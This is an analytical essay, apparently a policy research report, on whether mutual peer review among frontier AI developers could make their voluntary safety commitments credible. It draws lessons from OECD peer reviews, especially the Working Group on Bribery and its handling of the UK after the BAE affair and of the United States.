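# Can mutual peer review make voluntary frontier AI safety commitments credible?

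## What peer review is, and when a promise is credible

In mutual peer review, members of a group examine one another's performance against a shared standard, publish their findings and later check what has changed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has reviewed its member countries' economic policies this way since 1961, and governments now use the method in fields as different as foreign bribery, nuclear safety and human rights. In most of these reviews, the reviewers have no power to punish. Developers of advanced AI have made safety promises that are also mostly voluntary, and it is an open question whether reviewing one another would give outsiders a reason to believe those promises.

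Suppose a company has promised to hold back a new model until certain safeguards work. The safeguards are late, a rival is about to release a model of similar strength, and the company loses customers each week it waits. Outsiders can't see whether the safeguards have passed their tests, or whether someone at the company has loosened the tests. The rival, the government and the public have to guess whether the company will keep waiting, and the rival's guess affects how careful the rival will be.

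Real promises have run into this pressure. In 2023 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

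*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from such models. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model's biology capabilities could help someone create dangerous weapons, then the company should bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model (Anthropic, 2026).

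### Review by equals

The usual definition comes from *Peer Review*, a paper that Fabrizio Pagani prepared with colleagues in the OECD's legal directorate. It describes the practice as a "systematic examination and assessment" of one state's performance by other states, with the ultimate goal of helping the reviewed state make better policy, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. A longer version, quoted in Bao and Hall's *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, adds that the examination is non-adversarial and relies heavily on mutual trust. Companies could review one another in the same way, provided they belong to one group, accept one standard and end their reviews with findings and recommendations.

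Pagani separates peer review from the related idea of peer pressure, which is the influence that fellow members exert through questions, criticism and comparison, without legal sanctions. Members can apply this pressure in private or by naming and shaming, which means publishing criticism of an identified member so that its reputation suffers.

Peer review differs from audits, inspections and court rulings mainly in who does the judging and what follows. Auditors are outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues want those who audit AI companies to be independent third parties, free from commercial influence. A competing developer could hardly meet that test, but it has worked on the same technical problems and knows that it will be reviewed in turn. An inspector acts for a regulator, which can threaten fines or other penalties. A court decides whether somebody broke a rule, and its ruling binds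 the parties, whereas peer reviewers can only make recommendations.

That last point holds even where the standard is binding. Members of the OECD's Working Group on Bribery review one another under a treaty, but a government that ignores the group's recommendations faces no penalty from the reviewers. Other reviews rely on soft law, meaning agreed standards or promises that are not legally binding, and these may not even be written down. Porter and Webb (2007), in *The Role of the OECD in the Orchestration of Global Knowledge Networks*, found that the OECD's economic reviewers work without explicit agreed criteria for core economic policy. They rely on shared understandings of good policy, which the organisation's permanent staff, the secretariat, carry from one review to the next. AI developers have not built up such shared understandings. Anthropic concedes in its current framework that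 developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### How a review runs

Lehtonen's *OECD and harder governance* (Universitat Pompeu Fabra, 2021) divides a typical OECD review into six stages: a desk study by a newly formed team, one or more visits, a draft report, a meeting of all the members, publication and follow-up. The Development Assistance Committee, where donor governments set standards for foreign aid, has documented its version in unusual detail.

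Under the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023), two member governments each supply two reviewers, who join a core team from the secretariat. The reviewed government submits a self-assessment at least eight weeks before the main visit, and some of its partners submit their own assessments. The team uses these and its own reading to propose three to five areas to focus on, then settles them with the government. The team spends four or five days at the aid ministry or agency and usually three to five more in a country that receives the aid, where it can compare the policy it heard about in the donor's capital with what people there describe.

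The team drafts its report and sends it to the government for a factual check. The whole committee then discusses the findings at a dedicated meeting and holds the government to account. An editing session follows, then the committee approves the text and the OECD publishes it. The government should issue a management response within six months, and the secretariat should conduct a mid-term review within three years. Both steps are "highly recommended" but not compulsory. In other review systems, the follow-up is a separate published report that records whether the member has carried out each recommendation fully, partly or not at all.

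The reviewed member takes part in several of these steps, and its role in the meeting matters most. According to the OECD, in the committee that reviews economic policy, two members lead the examination, the secretariat writes the draft, and all members, including the one under review, have to agree on the final report. Porter and Webb point out that this amounts to a veto over publication for the reviewed member, and that politically sensitive recommendations occasionally disappear. Published reports still contain plenty of criticism, but a reader cannot tell from the final text what the draft contained.

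The visit has its own weakness, which is that the reviewed side almost always knows more than the reviewers. Comley (2007) observed this in *Peer review in the context of regional integration* after two years as vice-chair of the economic committee. Reviewers depend on what their hosts choose to disclose, and the hosts will disclose less if they fear that someone will use the information against them in another negotiation. Comley was talking about governments and assumed that every country gains when the others succeed. Two companies racing to release the same kind of product cannot assume this. They may both gain if neither causes a disaster, but this narrower common interest would have to be enough to make them open their files.

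### What there is to review

A review can assess implementation, compliance or effectiveness, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Jongen (2021) distinguishes the three in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*. Implementation means that a member has adopted the rules and set up the offices it promised, compliance means that it follows the rules, and effectiveness means that the problem shrinks. For example, a government implements a ban on foreign bribery by passing a law and complies by investigating and prosecuting companies, and the ban is effective if fewer companies pay bribes.

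For an AI developer, implementation would be adopting a policy that requires certain tests before release. Compliance would be running the tests and delaying release when a model fails them. Effectiveness would be a lower risk of severe harm. Implementation is easy to check from the developer's website, while checking compliance usually requires inside access. Effectiveness may be impossible for any reviewer to assess for now. Jongen notes that there are no reliable figures on the extent of bribery, even though it is an old and common crime. With AI catastrophes, there are no past cases to count.

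A change after a review also doesn't prove that the review caused it. Governments sometimes adopt recommendations they had already planned to follow, and several bodies may be pressing them at once. Jongen therefore asked participants in the bribery reviews what they thought the process achieved, rather than trying to measure its effect from outside. Much of the evidence on peer review also consists of participants' opinions.

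### Why anyone keeps a promise without being forced

Scholars of international law have three explanations for why states comply with agreements, and Jongen connects each of them to peer review.

The enforcement school holds that a state complies when it expects to gain from doing so. The consequences it weighs may be material, such as the staff needed to enforce a law, or social, such as damage to the country's standing. On this view, a review is useful because it raises the chance that other members will detect and expose a member that cheats. It also reassures those who comply. A country that prosecutes bribery puts its own exporters at a disadvantage if other countries don't, so each government wants to know what the rest are doing. This explanation fits the race between AI developers most closely, and it implies that a review nobody reads will have little effect.

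The management school starts from the observation that many breaches are accidental. The member meant to comply but lacked money, skill or a clear idea of what the rule required. Punishing it achieves nothing and may do harm, so a review should clarify the obligation, pass on methods that worked elsewhere and help build capacity. Some AI developers face similar difficulties. Anthropic reported that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. A company in that position may honestly not know whether its promise now requires it to act, and other developers' experience with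 the same tests could help more than their criticism.

Constructivists, the third group, hold that states keep promises they regard as legitimate because doing so is part of being a proper member of the group. They expect reviews to work slowly, as officials meet year after year and come to share a view of what decent governments do. Porter and Webb use this theory to explain why the United States let the OECD's 2004 economic survey of the country call for tax increases that the Bush administration had rejected. Washington supplied a quarter of the OECD's funding and could have blocked the text, but Porter and Webb argue that using the veto would have looked improper to the other members. The example is good evidence that a powerful government will tolerate criticism, but much weaker evidence that the government will act on it. Porter and Webb also acknowledge that the largest members have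 the most influence on the standards.

Many scholars think the three explanations complement each other, and *Peer reviews* (Conzelmann, 2023) found that different OECD reviews follow different logics. Scholars disagree sharply only about pressure. Comley, who was involved in the process, doubted that peers can make a country adopt a policy it does not want, unless the policy is in its interest anyway and the review convinces it of this. If Comley is right, what looks like successful pressure is mostly learning. That would weaken the case that peer review could hold a company to a promise when breaking it is to the company's advantage.

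### A condition for credibility

That moment is the one that counts. A commitment is credible, in the definition given in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. Belief can be naive, though, so a stricter version is more useful: a credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect its maker to keep even when breaking it would pay. The enforcement school's reasoning yields a simple test. A promise holds when

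p × C > G

where p is the chance that somebody finds a breach and publishes it in time, C is the cost that publication brings to the company, and G is what the company gains from the breach. If exposure would cost four times what the breach earns, p has to be above one in four.

**The chance p** is high only if reviewers see enough to notice the breach, the group lets them publish it, and publication comes early enough to matter. A veto over the final report can bring p close to zero however good the investigators are. Timing is the harder problem for AI. The OECD surveys most member economies about every two years, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose extra reviews whenever a company releases a model or has a serious incident, plus continuous automated monitoring. A report published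 a year after an unsafe release may still embarrass the company, but it is too late to prevent the release.

**The cost, C,** includes only losses that follow from exposure, such as customers leaving, staff resigning, partners becoming wary, or a regulator taking an interest. It is the cost the company expects when it makes the decision. A company that has seen a competitor publicly criticized without further consequences will expect a low cost.

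**The gain, G,** is the advantage of releasing earlier or spending less on safeguards, and it depends on what rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players who fell behind a rival turned to unsafe development. The result is suggestive at best, because the race was short and stylised, the risks fell only on the player who took them, and the finding came from exploratory analysis. It is consistent, though, with the executive's remark about competitors. G is likely to be largest when a rival is about to release, which is also when outsiders most need the promise to hold.

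Peer review might reduce G as well as raise p. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then delay its most capable models until its overall risk reduction at least matched theirs. The company adds that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether this condition is met. A review among developers could plausibly supply that information, even if it never shamed anyone.

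Making a weak review's criticism harsher raises C, but it can also lower p, because members who fear the report tell the reviewers less. Lehtonen argues that more blaming and shaming can alienate the reviewed government and replace frank debate with guarded negotiation, and Comley makes a similar objection to sanctions. Whether the product rises or falls depends on how much the reviewers can find out without the reviewed member's cooperation.

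This arithmetic doesn't cover every case. A company that can't build the safeguard will fail to keep its promise whatever the values of p and C, and one whose staff would refuse to ship without the safeguard will keep its promise without a threat. A company can also change the promise. Anthropic announced its 2026 revision openly, gave its reasons and added regular risk reports with provision for outside review, so there was no hidden breach to discover. Retreating from an existing commitment is backsliding. When a company does this publicly, p is already one, so better detection can't help, and only a C larger than G can hold the company to its earlier promise.

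## How the OECD Working Group on Bribery reviews its members, and with what result

The Working Group on Bribery monitors a binding treaty, so its work is not purely soft law. The Anti-Bribery Convention legally requires 46 countries to criminalize bribing foreign public officials in international business (OECD, 2026). Article 12 also requires them to cooperate in systematic follow-up, so they cannot opt out of the reviews. But the reviewers cannot fine a government or order its prosecutors to open a case.

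This makes the group a favourable test for peer review. Jongen chose it because it runs the oldest and most developed anti-corruption review, and its members are fairly similar industrialised countries. If it struggles to change what governments do, other anti-corruption reviews probably struggle more. It also checks whether prosecutors pursue companies that pay bribes, whereas the Council of Europe and the United Nations run reviews that don't assess compliance. AI developers would start without a treaty, so the group's successes may not carry over to them, and its failures should worry anyone designing a review for them.

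The incentive to cheat is similar in foreign bribery and frontier AI safety. Before the Convention, many European governments condoned foreign bribery and even encouraged it through tax benefits. The United States had restricted its own companies since 1977 and wanted other countries to do the same, so that its exporters would stop losing contracts to rivals who paid bribes. In *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*, Bonucci, formerly the OECD's director for legal affairs, and Daniel (2026) call the level playing field a collective good that survives only if each country polices its own companies. Article 5 of the Convention forbids prosecutors to take national economic interest into account, but someone has to monitor whether they comply.

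### From the questionnaire to the published report

The group reviews each country in phases (OECD, 2024). In Phase 1 it compares the country's laws with the Convention, without a visit. In Phase 2 reviewers visit the country to examine the structures for enforcing those laws and how officials apply them. Phase 3 covers the weaknesses found in Phase 2 and the country's enforcement record. Phase 4, which began in 2016, continues to cover enforcement and focuses more on each country's particular problems. Over the phases, the emphasis moves from implementation to compliance.

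Under the OECD's monitoring guide for Phase 4 (2023), two countries lead each evaluation. Where possible, one has a legal system similar to that of the country under review, and one took part in that country's previous review. Each lead country normally appoints two experts, at least one of whom should be a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. Secretariat staff complete the team.

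Every member agrees to help examine two others during the cycle and pays for its own experts' travel. An official who questions Spain one year may have to answer Spanish questions a few years later, which gives reviewers a reason to be fair and perhaps also lenient. The secretariat takes part in every review to keep the standard consistent.

The country first answers a standard questionnaire and questions specific to its case, and attaches supporting documents. The team then visits for two to four days. It meets ministries, prosecutors, judges and members of parliament, as well as companies and civil society groups, and compares their answers. For example, a ministry and the police may give different accounts of how closely they cooperate. The government must make available the officials the team asks to see. Its representatives may sit in on sessions with people outside government, but they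 should not intervene.

Their silent presence may still matter, because people who give information about enforcement failures face a genuine risk of retaliation in some countries, according to Bonucci and Daniel, who took part in the group's 2026 consultation on the next phase. A government also need not disclose anything that its own laws protect, and the published report omits discussions of pending cases. Prosecutors have good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents the public from checking the reviewers' judgement on the cases that matter most.

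After the visit, the secretariat drafts a report, the two lead countries revise it, and the reviewed government sends corrections and comments. Members receive the draft at least three weeks before the plenary, the meeting of the whole group. If the lead countries disagree with each other or with the secretariat, the draft must record the disagreement so that the full group can settle it.

The plenary reads each report three times. Members debate the substance at the first reading, then the review team and the country withdraw to revise the text. At the second reading, members settle the recommendations and the press release, and decide whether the country needs additional measures. They adopt the report at the third.

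The Working Group adopts each report by "consensus minus one," meaning that everyone except the reviewed country must agree. That country can insist that the report include its objections, but it cannot block publication. A close ally could in principle withhold its agreement on the country's behalf. But the rule removes the veto that weakens the OECD's economic surveys, which would be the easiest way for a member to keep a bad finding from the public.

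Governments argue over the wording instead. One delegate told Jongen that negotiating the press release sometimes took longer than negotiating the report. The OECD publishes both as soon as possible after adoption. Within two months, the government must also translate the summary, recommendations and press release into a national language and post them on an official website. Local journalists therefore don't have to read a technical report in English or French.

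### What the group does about inaction

A year after adoption, the secretariat reminds the government that it should be making progress. Within two years, the government must send a written report that answers every recommendation and explains any failure to act. The lead countries and the secretariat propose a grade for each recommendation, and the full group decides whether the country has implemented it fully, partly or not at all. The OECD then publishes the government's account with the group's conclusions as a cover note, so readers can compare what the government claims with what its peers accepted.

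If serious gaps remain, the group can demand extra reports or repeat the evaluation. A repeat of Phase 4, called Phase 4bis, concentrates on the worst deficiencies. The group can also order one when poor attendance during the visit left the reviewers unable to judge. These repeats can take a long time. In June 2023, seven years after Phase 4 began, members were still considering an extra follow-up report to Argentina's repeat of Phase 3, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023).

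The group can also take "additional measures" when a member does not act. Its guide lists eleven, in no required order, and members may invent others. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of the plenary of 11 to 14 March 2025 gives an idea of which ones the group uses.

| Measure | What it involves | In use at the March 2025 plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited reporting | The country reports more often, up to every meeting | Germany |
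| Monitoring sub-group | A few members follow the country and meet its officials | Hungary |
| Letter from the chair | The chair writes to the responsible minister | Germany, Hungary, Norway, Spain |
| Diplomatic engagement | The country's ambassador attends a plenary | Denmark |
| Action plan | The country proposes steps, which the group assesses | Hungary, Mexico, Poland |
| Technical or high-level mission | A delegation meets officials or ministers in the country | Peru, Slovenia |
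| High-priority label | An unimplemented recommendation goes on a public list | None recorded |
| Suspension | The group publicly holds the country back from the next phase | None recorded |
| Public statement | The group formally expresses concern | None recorded |
| Due-diligence warning | The group advises that companies from the country may need closer checks | None recorded |

Most of these measures take up some officials' time and cause the government some embarrassment. The due-diligence warning could also cost the country's companies money, because foreign banks and business partners might examine them more closely or avoid them. It would hurt honest exporters too, which may be why the group has to warn the country confidentially first. The warning is the closest the review comes to a material penalty, since it has no formal sanctions, and it works only if people outside the group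 act on the advice.

Germany's case shows that reviewers can do little about a parliamentary timetable. The group wanted Germany to change its rules on when companies are liable for bribery, and the chair had already sent a letter. In March 2025 the German delegation reported on the recent election and the coalition talks. The group asked the delegation to report again in June on what the coalition agreement contained.

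Norway had made limited progress on key recommendations. The group decided to write to Norway's justice minister and asked for a further report in March 2027, two years later, on legislation, guidelines for prosecutors and the capacity of the country's economic crime unit. Spain's results were mixed. The group also sent a letter to Spain's justice minister, set the same deadline for selected recommendations and asked for yearly enforcement figures.

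Denmark missed the deadlines for both its one-year and its two-year follow-up reports. Its delegates apologised, and the Working Group decided to invite the Danish ambassador to the next plenary. At that meeting, in June 2025, the group adopted the follow-up report on Denmark (OECD, 2025). The pressure may well have helped, although Denmark might have submitted the report anyway. Officials can finish a late report without persuading parliament, so we can learn little from this episode about whether such pressure works for harder reforms.

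The group rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient and asked for a new one, with specific actions and dates, by June. It had sent a high-level mission to Peru in January because it was worried about new legislation and the independence of the country's prosecutors. Peru's government expressed commitment, and the group asked for a written update.

Many of these countries are rich and well administered. Lack of capacity, the management school's explanation, may fit some members, but it is a weak explanation for Norway and Germany, which have capable ministries and had received precise recommendations. Their governments had not given the reforms enough priority, or could not get them through in time.

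Bonucci and Daniel observe that only a narrow specialist audience reads the Working Group's work, and participants in the 2026 consultation complained that information about the group is hard to find. The OECD has started a pilot dashboard, updated after each plenary, that shows which countries are under additional measures. According to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Interactive Dashboard to Monitor Implementation of OECD Foreign Bribery Convention Launched* (2025), a yellow point marks an issue on which measures have been pending for less than five years, and a red point marks one open for longer.

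The Working Group is used to long waits, and its colour code includes a category for those of more than five years. It intended to finish Phase 4 within five to seven years, but the schedule runs from 2016 to 2026. This slow pace is less of a problem for reviewing foreign bribery than it would be for AI, because the offence changes slowly.

### How a follow-up report grades a country

In its latest review of Lithuania, for example, the group adopted a Phase 3 report in December 2023 and gave the government two years to report back, according to the OECD's *Lithuania must improve foreign bribery enforcement and corporate liability law* (2023). In December 2025 the group decided that Lithuania had fully implemented 27 of the report's 49 recommendations, partly implemented 14 and not implemented 8, according to STT's *OECD Acknowledges Lithuania’s Significant Progress in Implementing Foreign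 Bribery Recommendations* (2025). STT is Lithuania's own anti-corruption agency, and it stressed that "only 8" were outstanding.

One of the eight was the first recommendation, which called for urgent legislation to fix a flaw in Lithuania's law on corporate liability. A court can hold a company liable for foreign bribery only if a shareholder knew of the crime, encouraged it or tolerated it, so a company may escape liability when a manager pays a bribe without the shareholders' knowledge. Two years after the recommendation, the flaw remained. In the follow-up report (OECD, 2025), the government responded that it had consulted certain institutions, which had expressed some sceptical views.

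Some of the recommendations that Lithuania fully implemented were much easier. It had to remind prosecutors to confiscate what a briber gained, and the Working Group accepted a letter from the Prosecutor General and at least nine training courses. It also had to monitor the media for bribery allegations, so an officer at the anti-corruption agency now searches news sites in five languages. The group rated this recommendation fully implemented without determining how well the searches work. It rated a recommendation about penalties only partially implemented because just 14 judges had attended a training event that covered the topic.

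The Working Group grades carefully and gives reasons that an outsider can assess. The total number of completed recommendations is less informative because it gives a reminder letter the same weight as a change in criminal liability. Lithuania deserves credit for completing 27 items and for raising prosecutors' salaries, which costs money. But a government that wanted to look cooperative while protecting its companies would complete much the same items first. An AI developer facing a follow-up report could likewise publish new guidance and train its staff without changing its rule for when it must delay a release.

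Chile did much worse than Lithuania, and publishing a grade was not enough by itself to get the Chilean government to act. In March 2023 the group looked at 18 recommendations that Chile had still not completed after earlier follow-up and found a lack of progress on all but one, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023) of that meeting.

### Pressure that stops at the delegate

Jongen's study helps to explain why. In 2015 Jongen sent a survey to 192 people who had taken part in the group's work, nearly all of them government delegates and the rest secretariat staff, and 74 replied (38.5%). Jongen also conducted 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020, 15 of them with delegates.

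Of Jongen's respondents, 76.1% said that the group exerted peer pressure on governments to a large extent or completely, but only 51.4% said the same of public pressure. Nine in ten of those who answered a question about their own position felt pressure to act on the recommendations they had received.

Delegates said in interviews that they were nervous before their reviews, and one recalled "quite a lot of aggression" in the discussion of the country's performance. Another described a repeat evaluation as "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us." Delegates fear repeats partly because they take up the time of many officials in several ministries. Delegates also reported cases in which the threat of further measures alone led a government to make at least a minimal effort.

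Delegates cannot carry out most of the recommendations themselves. About half of the delegates work for justice ministries, prosecution services or attorneys general, but the reforms may need action from the finance ministry, the accounting profession or parliament, who do not attend the meetings in Paris. One delegate found the justice ministry helpful because its staff had to attend, while the finance ministry kept its distance. Another told the government about a negative report and found that it "hardly caused a stir."

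Publicity should reach further because it embarrasses the whole government, but many voters believe that bribes paid abroad do not affect them, so politicians give foreign bribery little attention. A scandal can change this, and one delegate's advice was to hope for a large one involving foreign bribery. Germany began to enforce its law more actively after a corruption scandal at Siemens, the electronics company, and Britain's reform of its bribery law also followed a scandal. Reviewers had already listed the flaws in the law by then, so a minister under pressure had remedies ready.

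Reviews also help officials who already want reform. Delegates quote the OECD's reports in disputes with other ministries and with companies, and criticism from abroad strengthens their case. This is probably the most useful lesson for AI. If safety researchers from several companies reviewed one another, they would take the findings back to their own executives, who had never met the reviewers. The findings could help a safety team win an argument it was already close to winning, but they would help much less if the company's leadership had already decided to release a model.

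Delegates repeatedly told Jongen that the outcome depended on political will. Many countries are short of prosecutors and money for complex investigations abroad, but how much a government spends on such investigations is largely a political choice too. Jongen concludes that the reviews do harm governments that fail to comply, but often by less than those governments gain from non-compliance. In the previous section's condition, this means the chance of exposure is fairly high but C is too small.

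The survey answers are good evidence that delegates feel pressure, but weak evidence that governments yield to it. They cannot prove what caused any reform, and Jongen does not claim that they do. More than 60% of the people who got the survey did not answer, and those who cared about the group may have been more likely to reply. The respondents run the reviews or share responsibility for acting on them, so they may overrate work to which they have given years, or blame other ministries for failures that were partly their own. The survey left out businesses, campaigners, journalists and political leaders. Delegates also cannot know what their governments would have done without the reviews.

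### Enforcement after 25 years

Enforcement figures do not depend on delegates' impressions, though they have their own problems. According to national data the OECD released in January 2026, the parties punished at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings between 1999 and 2024. They imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative and civil cases.

That is about 29 individuals a year for all the parties combined, in economies that account for over two-thirds of world exports. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind. Some of them may have few exporters and little bribery to find, though Jongen points out that many countries with large export sectors don't enforce the Convention actively either. Jongen also cites an earlier OECD count, in which 21 of the 44 parties at the time had never concluded a case. The two counts may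 use slightly different definitions, but if they are comparable, a few more countries have started to enforce the law.

New criminal sanctions against individuals have fallen from roughly 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to around 22 a year between 2022 and 2024. Three years is a short period for cases this complex, however, and the number of criminal proceedings under way has risen. Much of the recent growth in sanctions has come from cases against companies, which prosecutors increasingly settle without a trial. The data therefore do not show a general collapse in enforcement, but they also give no sign that enforcement has accelerated over 25 years of reviews.

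It is hard to say how much of the total to credit to peer review. Before 1997, according to Bonucci and Daniel, the United States was the only country that policed its own companies abroad. Thirty countries have now punished somebody for foreign bribery. But the Convention and the reviews arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at totals. The totals also include cases from the United States, which had banned foreign bribery two decades before the Convention and has historically been the most active enforcer.

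There is a little evidence on bribery itself. Jongen cites a survey experiment in Vietnam by Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky, who found that multinationals subject to the Convention bribed less than multinationals from countries outside it. This is encouraging, and it comes closer to measuring effectiveness than any count of convictions. But it covers only one country, and again it does not separate the effect of the reviews from that of the treaty.

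The group has done best with implementation. Bonucci and Daniel write that most parties now have laws broadly in line with the Convention, so there is less to gain from reviewing statutes again. Reviewers can compare a law with the treaty and see what is missing, but it is much harder for them to detect an investigation that never began. Convictions are public, whereas a prosecutor who sets aside a tip about a large exporter may leave no trace that a visiting team could find in four days. Governments supply the enforcement statistics themselves, and a decline appears in them only after a delay. Reviewers would have the same difficulty detecting that an AI company had quietly dropped a safety test.

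The group is now designing Phase 5, and Bonucci and Daniel have urged it to rely less on what governments report. They suggest that business associations, lawyers, academics and civil society groups each name a contact who would send the secretariat case tracking and complaints in a common format before every plenary. Going through these contacts would also give some protection to people who fear retaliation. They kept the proposal cheap because the group's budget is tight and several governments are tired of overlapping reviews.

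They also warn against lighter reviews for countries with a good record. A country that has enforced its laws well can cut back quickly, and reviewers who trust its past performance will not be watching closely when it does. Lighter reviews are still attractive because the group has little money, and Phase 4 has already moved towards reviews that differ from country to country.

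## Pressure from peers on the United Kingdom after 2006 and the United States after 2025

Britain and the United States, two of the Working Group's most important members, have each publicly retreated from enforcing the ban on foreign bribery. Britain dropped a major investigation of its largest arms manufacturer in December 2006, and the United States paused its criminal enforcement in February 2025. Other members objected both times. Britain passed a much stricter bribery law more than three years later. The United States resumed work on foreign bribery cases after four months, but on narrower terms that it set itself.

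### Britain drops the BAE investigation

The British investigation concerned Al Yamamah, an arms deal between BAE Systems and the Saudi government. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes the most complex fraud and bribery cases in most of the United Kingdom, was examining whether BAE had paid bribes. When the SFO stopped the investigation, the government cited national and international security. Saudi Arabia had threatened to end its cooperation against terrorism.

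Article 5 of the Convention bars prosecutors from considering economic interests or relations with other states, but it does not mention national security. A threat to stop sharing intelligence can be described as either a security problem or a diplomatic one. If calling it a security problem is always enough to justify dropping a case, companies are least likely to be prosecuted for bribing governments that their own country depends on.

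The Working Group quickly published a statement of serious concern, in January 2007, and took up the case again in March, together with Britain's scheduled follow-up report. The OECD (2007) announced afterwards that members welcomed the British delegation's openness but still had serious concerns about whether the decision was consistent with the Convention. They also noted that Britain had not yet prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery and ordered a repeat evaluation.

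The group could not reopen the investigation, but it could ask why Britain had no prosecutions and whether it was making progress on a new bribery law. According to the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the report of the repeat evaluation, in 1999 the group had expressed "serious concerns" about British legislation. After Britain amended the law in 2001, the group asked for a comprehensive statute in 2002 and modern legislation in 2005, without success.

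The existing law was poorly suited to the offence. It treated a bribe as a wrong against the employer, or "principal", of the person who took it, so a defendant might argue that the principal had agreed to the payment. Companies were hard to convict because prosecutors had to prove that someone very senior was personally guilty.

Examiners from Canada and France spent three days in London in April 2008, and the group adopted their report that October. The group was "disappointed and seriously concerned" at Britain's performance. It objected that prosecutors needed the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government, to bring a foreign bribery case. It also wanted a more independent Serious Fraud Office. It gave Britain some credit for funding a specialised police unit and for its first foreign bribery conviction, obtained only a month earlier.

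The group asked for a written report on the legislation's progress at each quarterly meeting. It also warned that, without an effective law, business partners and development banks might need to carry out "increased due diligence" on British companies. That prospect would have given exporters a reason to want the new law, or at least to stop opposing it.

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to English law, published its final proposals in November 2008. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it came into force in July 2011. The Act created a separate offence of bribing a foreign public official and another for companies that fail to prevent bribery. Under the second offence, prosecutors no longer have to find a guilty director. If someone acting for the company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is liable unless it can show that it had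 adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

### What made Britain change its law

The Act came 18 months after the group's October 2008 report, the harshest it had written on Britain, and dealt with much of what the report criticised. But the group's recommendations were not enough by themselves, because it had been giving similar advice since 1999, and before the BAE affair that advice had led only to the 2001 amendment. The Law Commission had published a consultation paper in November 2007, five months before the examiners arrived, so the 2008 report cannot have started the reform.

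The domestic scandal is an obvious rival explanation, because it made a technical subject politically embarrassing and ministers needed to show that they took bribery seriously. But the public controversy was about why the government had let BAE escape an investigation. Anger over that does not lead directly to a new rule on corporate liability, and the government could have responded with an inquiry or a change at the SFO instead.

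Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade kept the scandal in public view by challenging the SFO's decision in court. In April 2008, a week after the examiners left London, the High Court ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the ruling in July, but the case had already made official papers on the decision public. The campaigners wanted the investigation revived, and the Bribery Act did not do that.

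American prosecutors probably frightened BAE more than the peer reviewers in Paris did. They opened their own investigation in 2007, and in March 2010 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the US government, and paid a $400 million fine. The plea came too late to prompt the Bribery Act, which was already before Parliament, but the investigation had been public for almost three years and had shown British ministers that another country would police their exporters if they did not.

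These causes are hard to separate because they influenced one another. The BAE case sharply raised the group's concern, and campaigners could quote the group's criticism. The content of the Act is the best evidence for the reviewers' influence. The Act created a foreign bribery offence and a new corporate liability, and it replaced the Attorney General's consent with that of senior prosecutors. All three changes answered criticisms in the group's report, although the Law Commission was working on the same problems. Peer review probably made the reform quicker and more thorough, but it is much less likely that peer review would have produced the Act without the scandal and the threat from American prosecutors.

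### Enforcement after the Bribery Act

The SFO concluded nine foreign bribery actions in the 30 months before the group's next full review of Britain, in 2012, but obtained sanctions in only two cases in the 27 months after it. The Act applies only to conduct after July 2011 and investigations take years, so these figures do not show that it failed. For the same reason, the nine earlier actions were concluded under the old law, which the group had called inadequate. Once the agency gave foreign bribery a higher priority, it could achieve a good deal even with poor legislation.

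The new corporate offence has since proved useful, though enforcement has been slow. In May 2026 Ultra Electronics, a defence company, accepted responsibility for failing to prevent bribery over public contracts in Algeria and Oman. It agreed to pay about £15 million, including the SFO's costs, according to *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), a survey of recent cases by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The investigation had reportedly taken about eight years.

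Parliament's bribery law did not settle the original dispute over how far a government may interfere in a sensitive prosecution. In June 2023, more than 16 years after the BAE decision, the OECD recorded that the group was still concerned about Britain's lack of progress on Article 5.

Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign organisation, rates exporting countries by how much they investigate and punish foreign bribery, taking their share of world exports into account. It classed seven countries as active enforcers in 2018, four in 2020 and only two, Switzerland and the United States, in 2022. Britain was classed as active in 2018 and 2020. Each rating covers several years of cases, so it is slow to reflect a change of policy. Even so, the system had come to depend heavily on the United States well before 2025.

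### The American record before the pause

The OECD's follow-up report of October 2022 credited American agencies with a "leading enforcement role" among the group's members (OECD, 2022). In the two years since the last review, the Justice Department had concluded cases against 11 companies, which agreed to pay at least $4.7 billion, some of it to other agencies and countries. It had also begun proceedings against 47 individuals and reported 34 convictions.

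The United States had fully implemented five of the group's nine recommendations, partly implemented three and not implemented one. The group graded strictly when it had asked for a law. It wanted lawyers, accountants and company service providers to be required to help detect money laundering. The House of Representatives had passed a bill but the Senate had not, so the group still graded the recommendation "not implemented".

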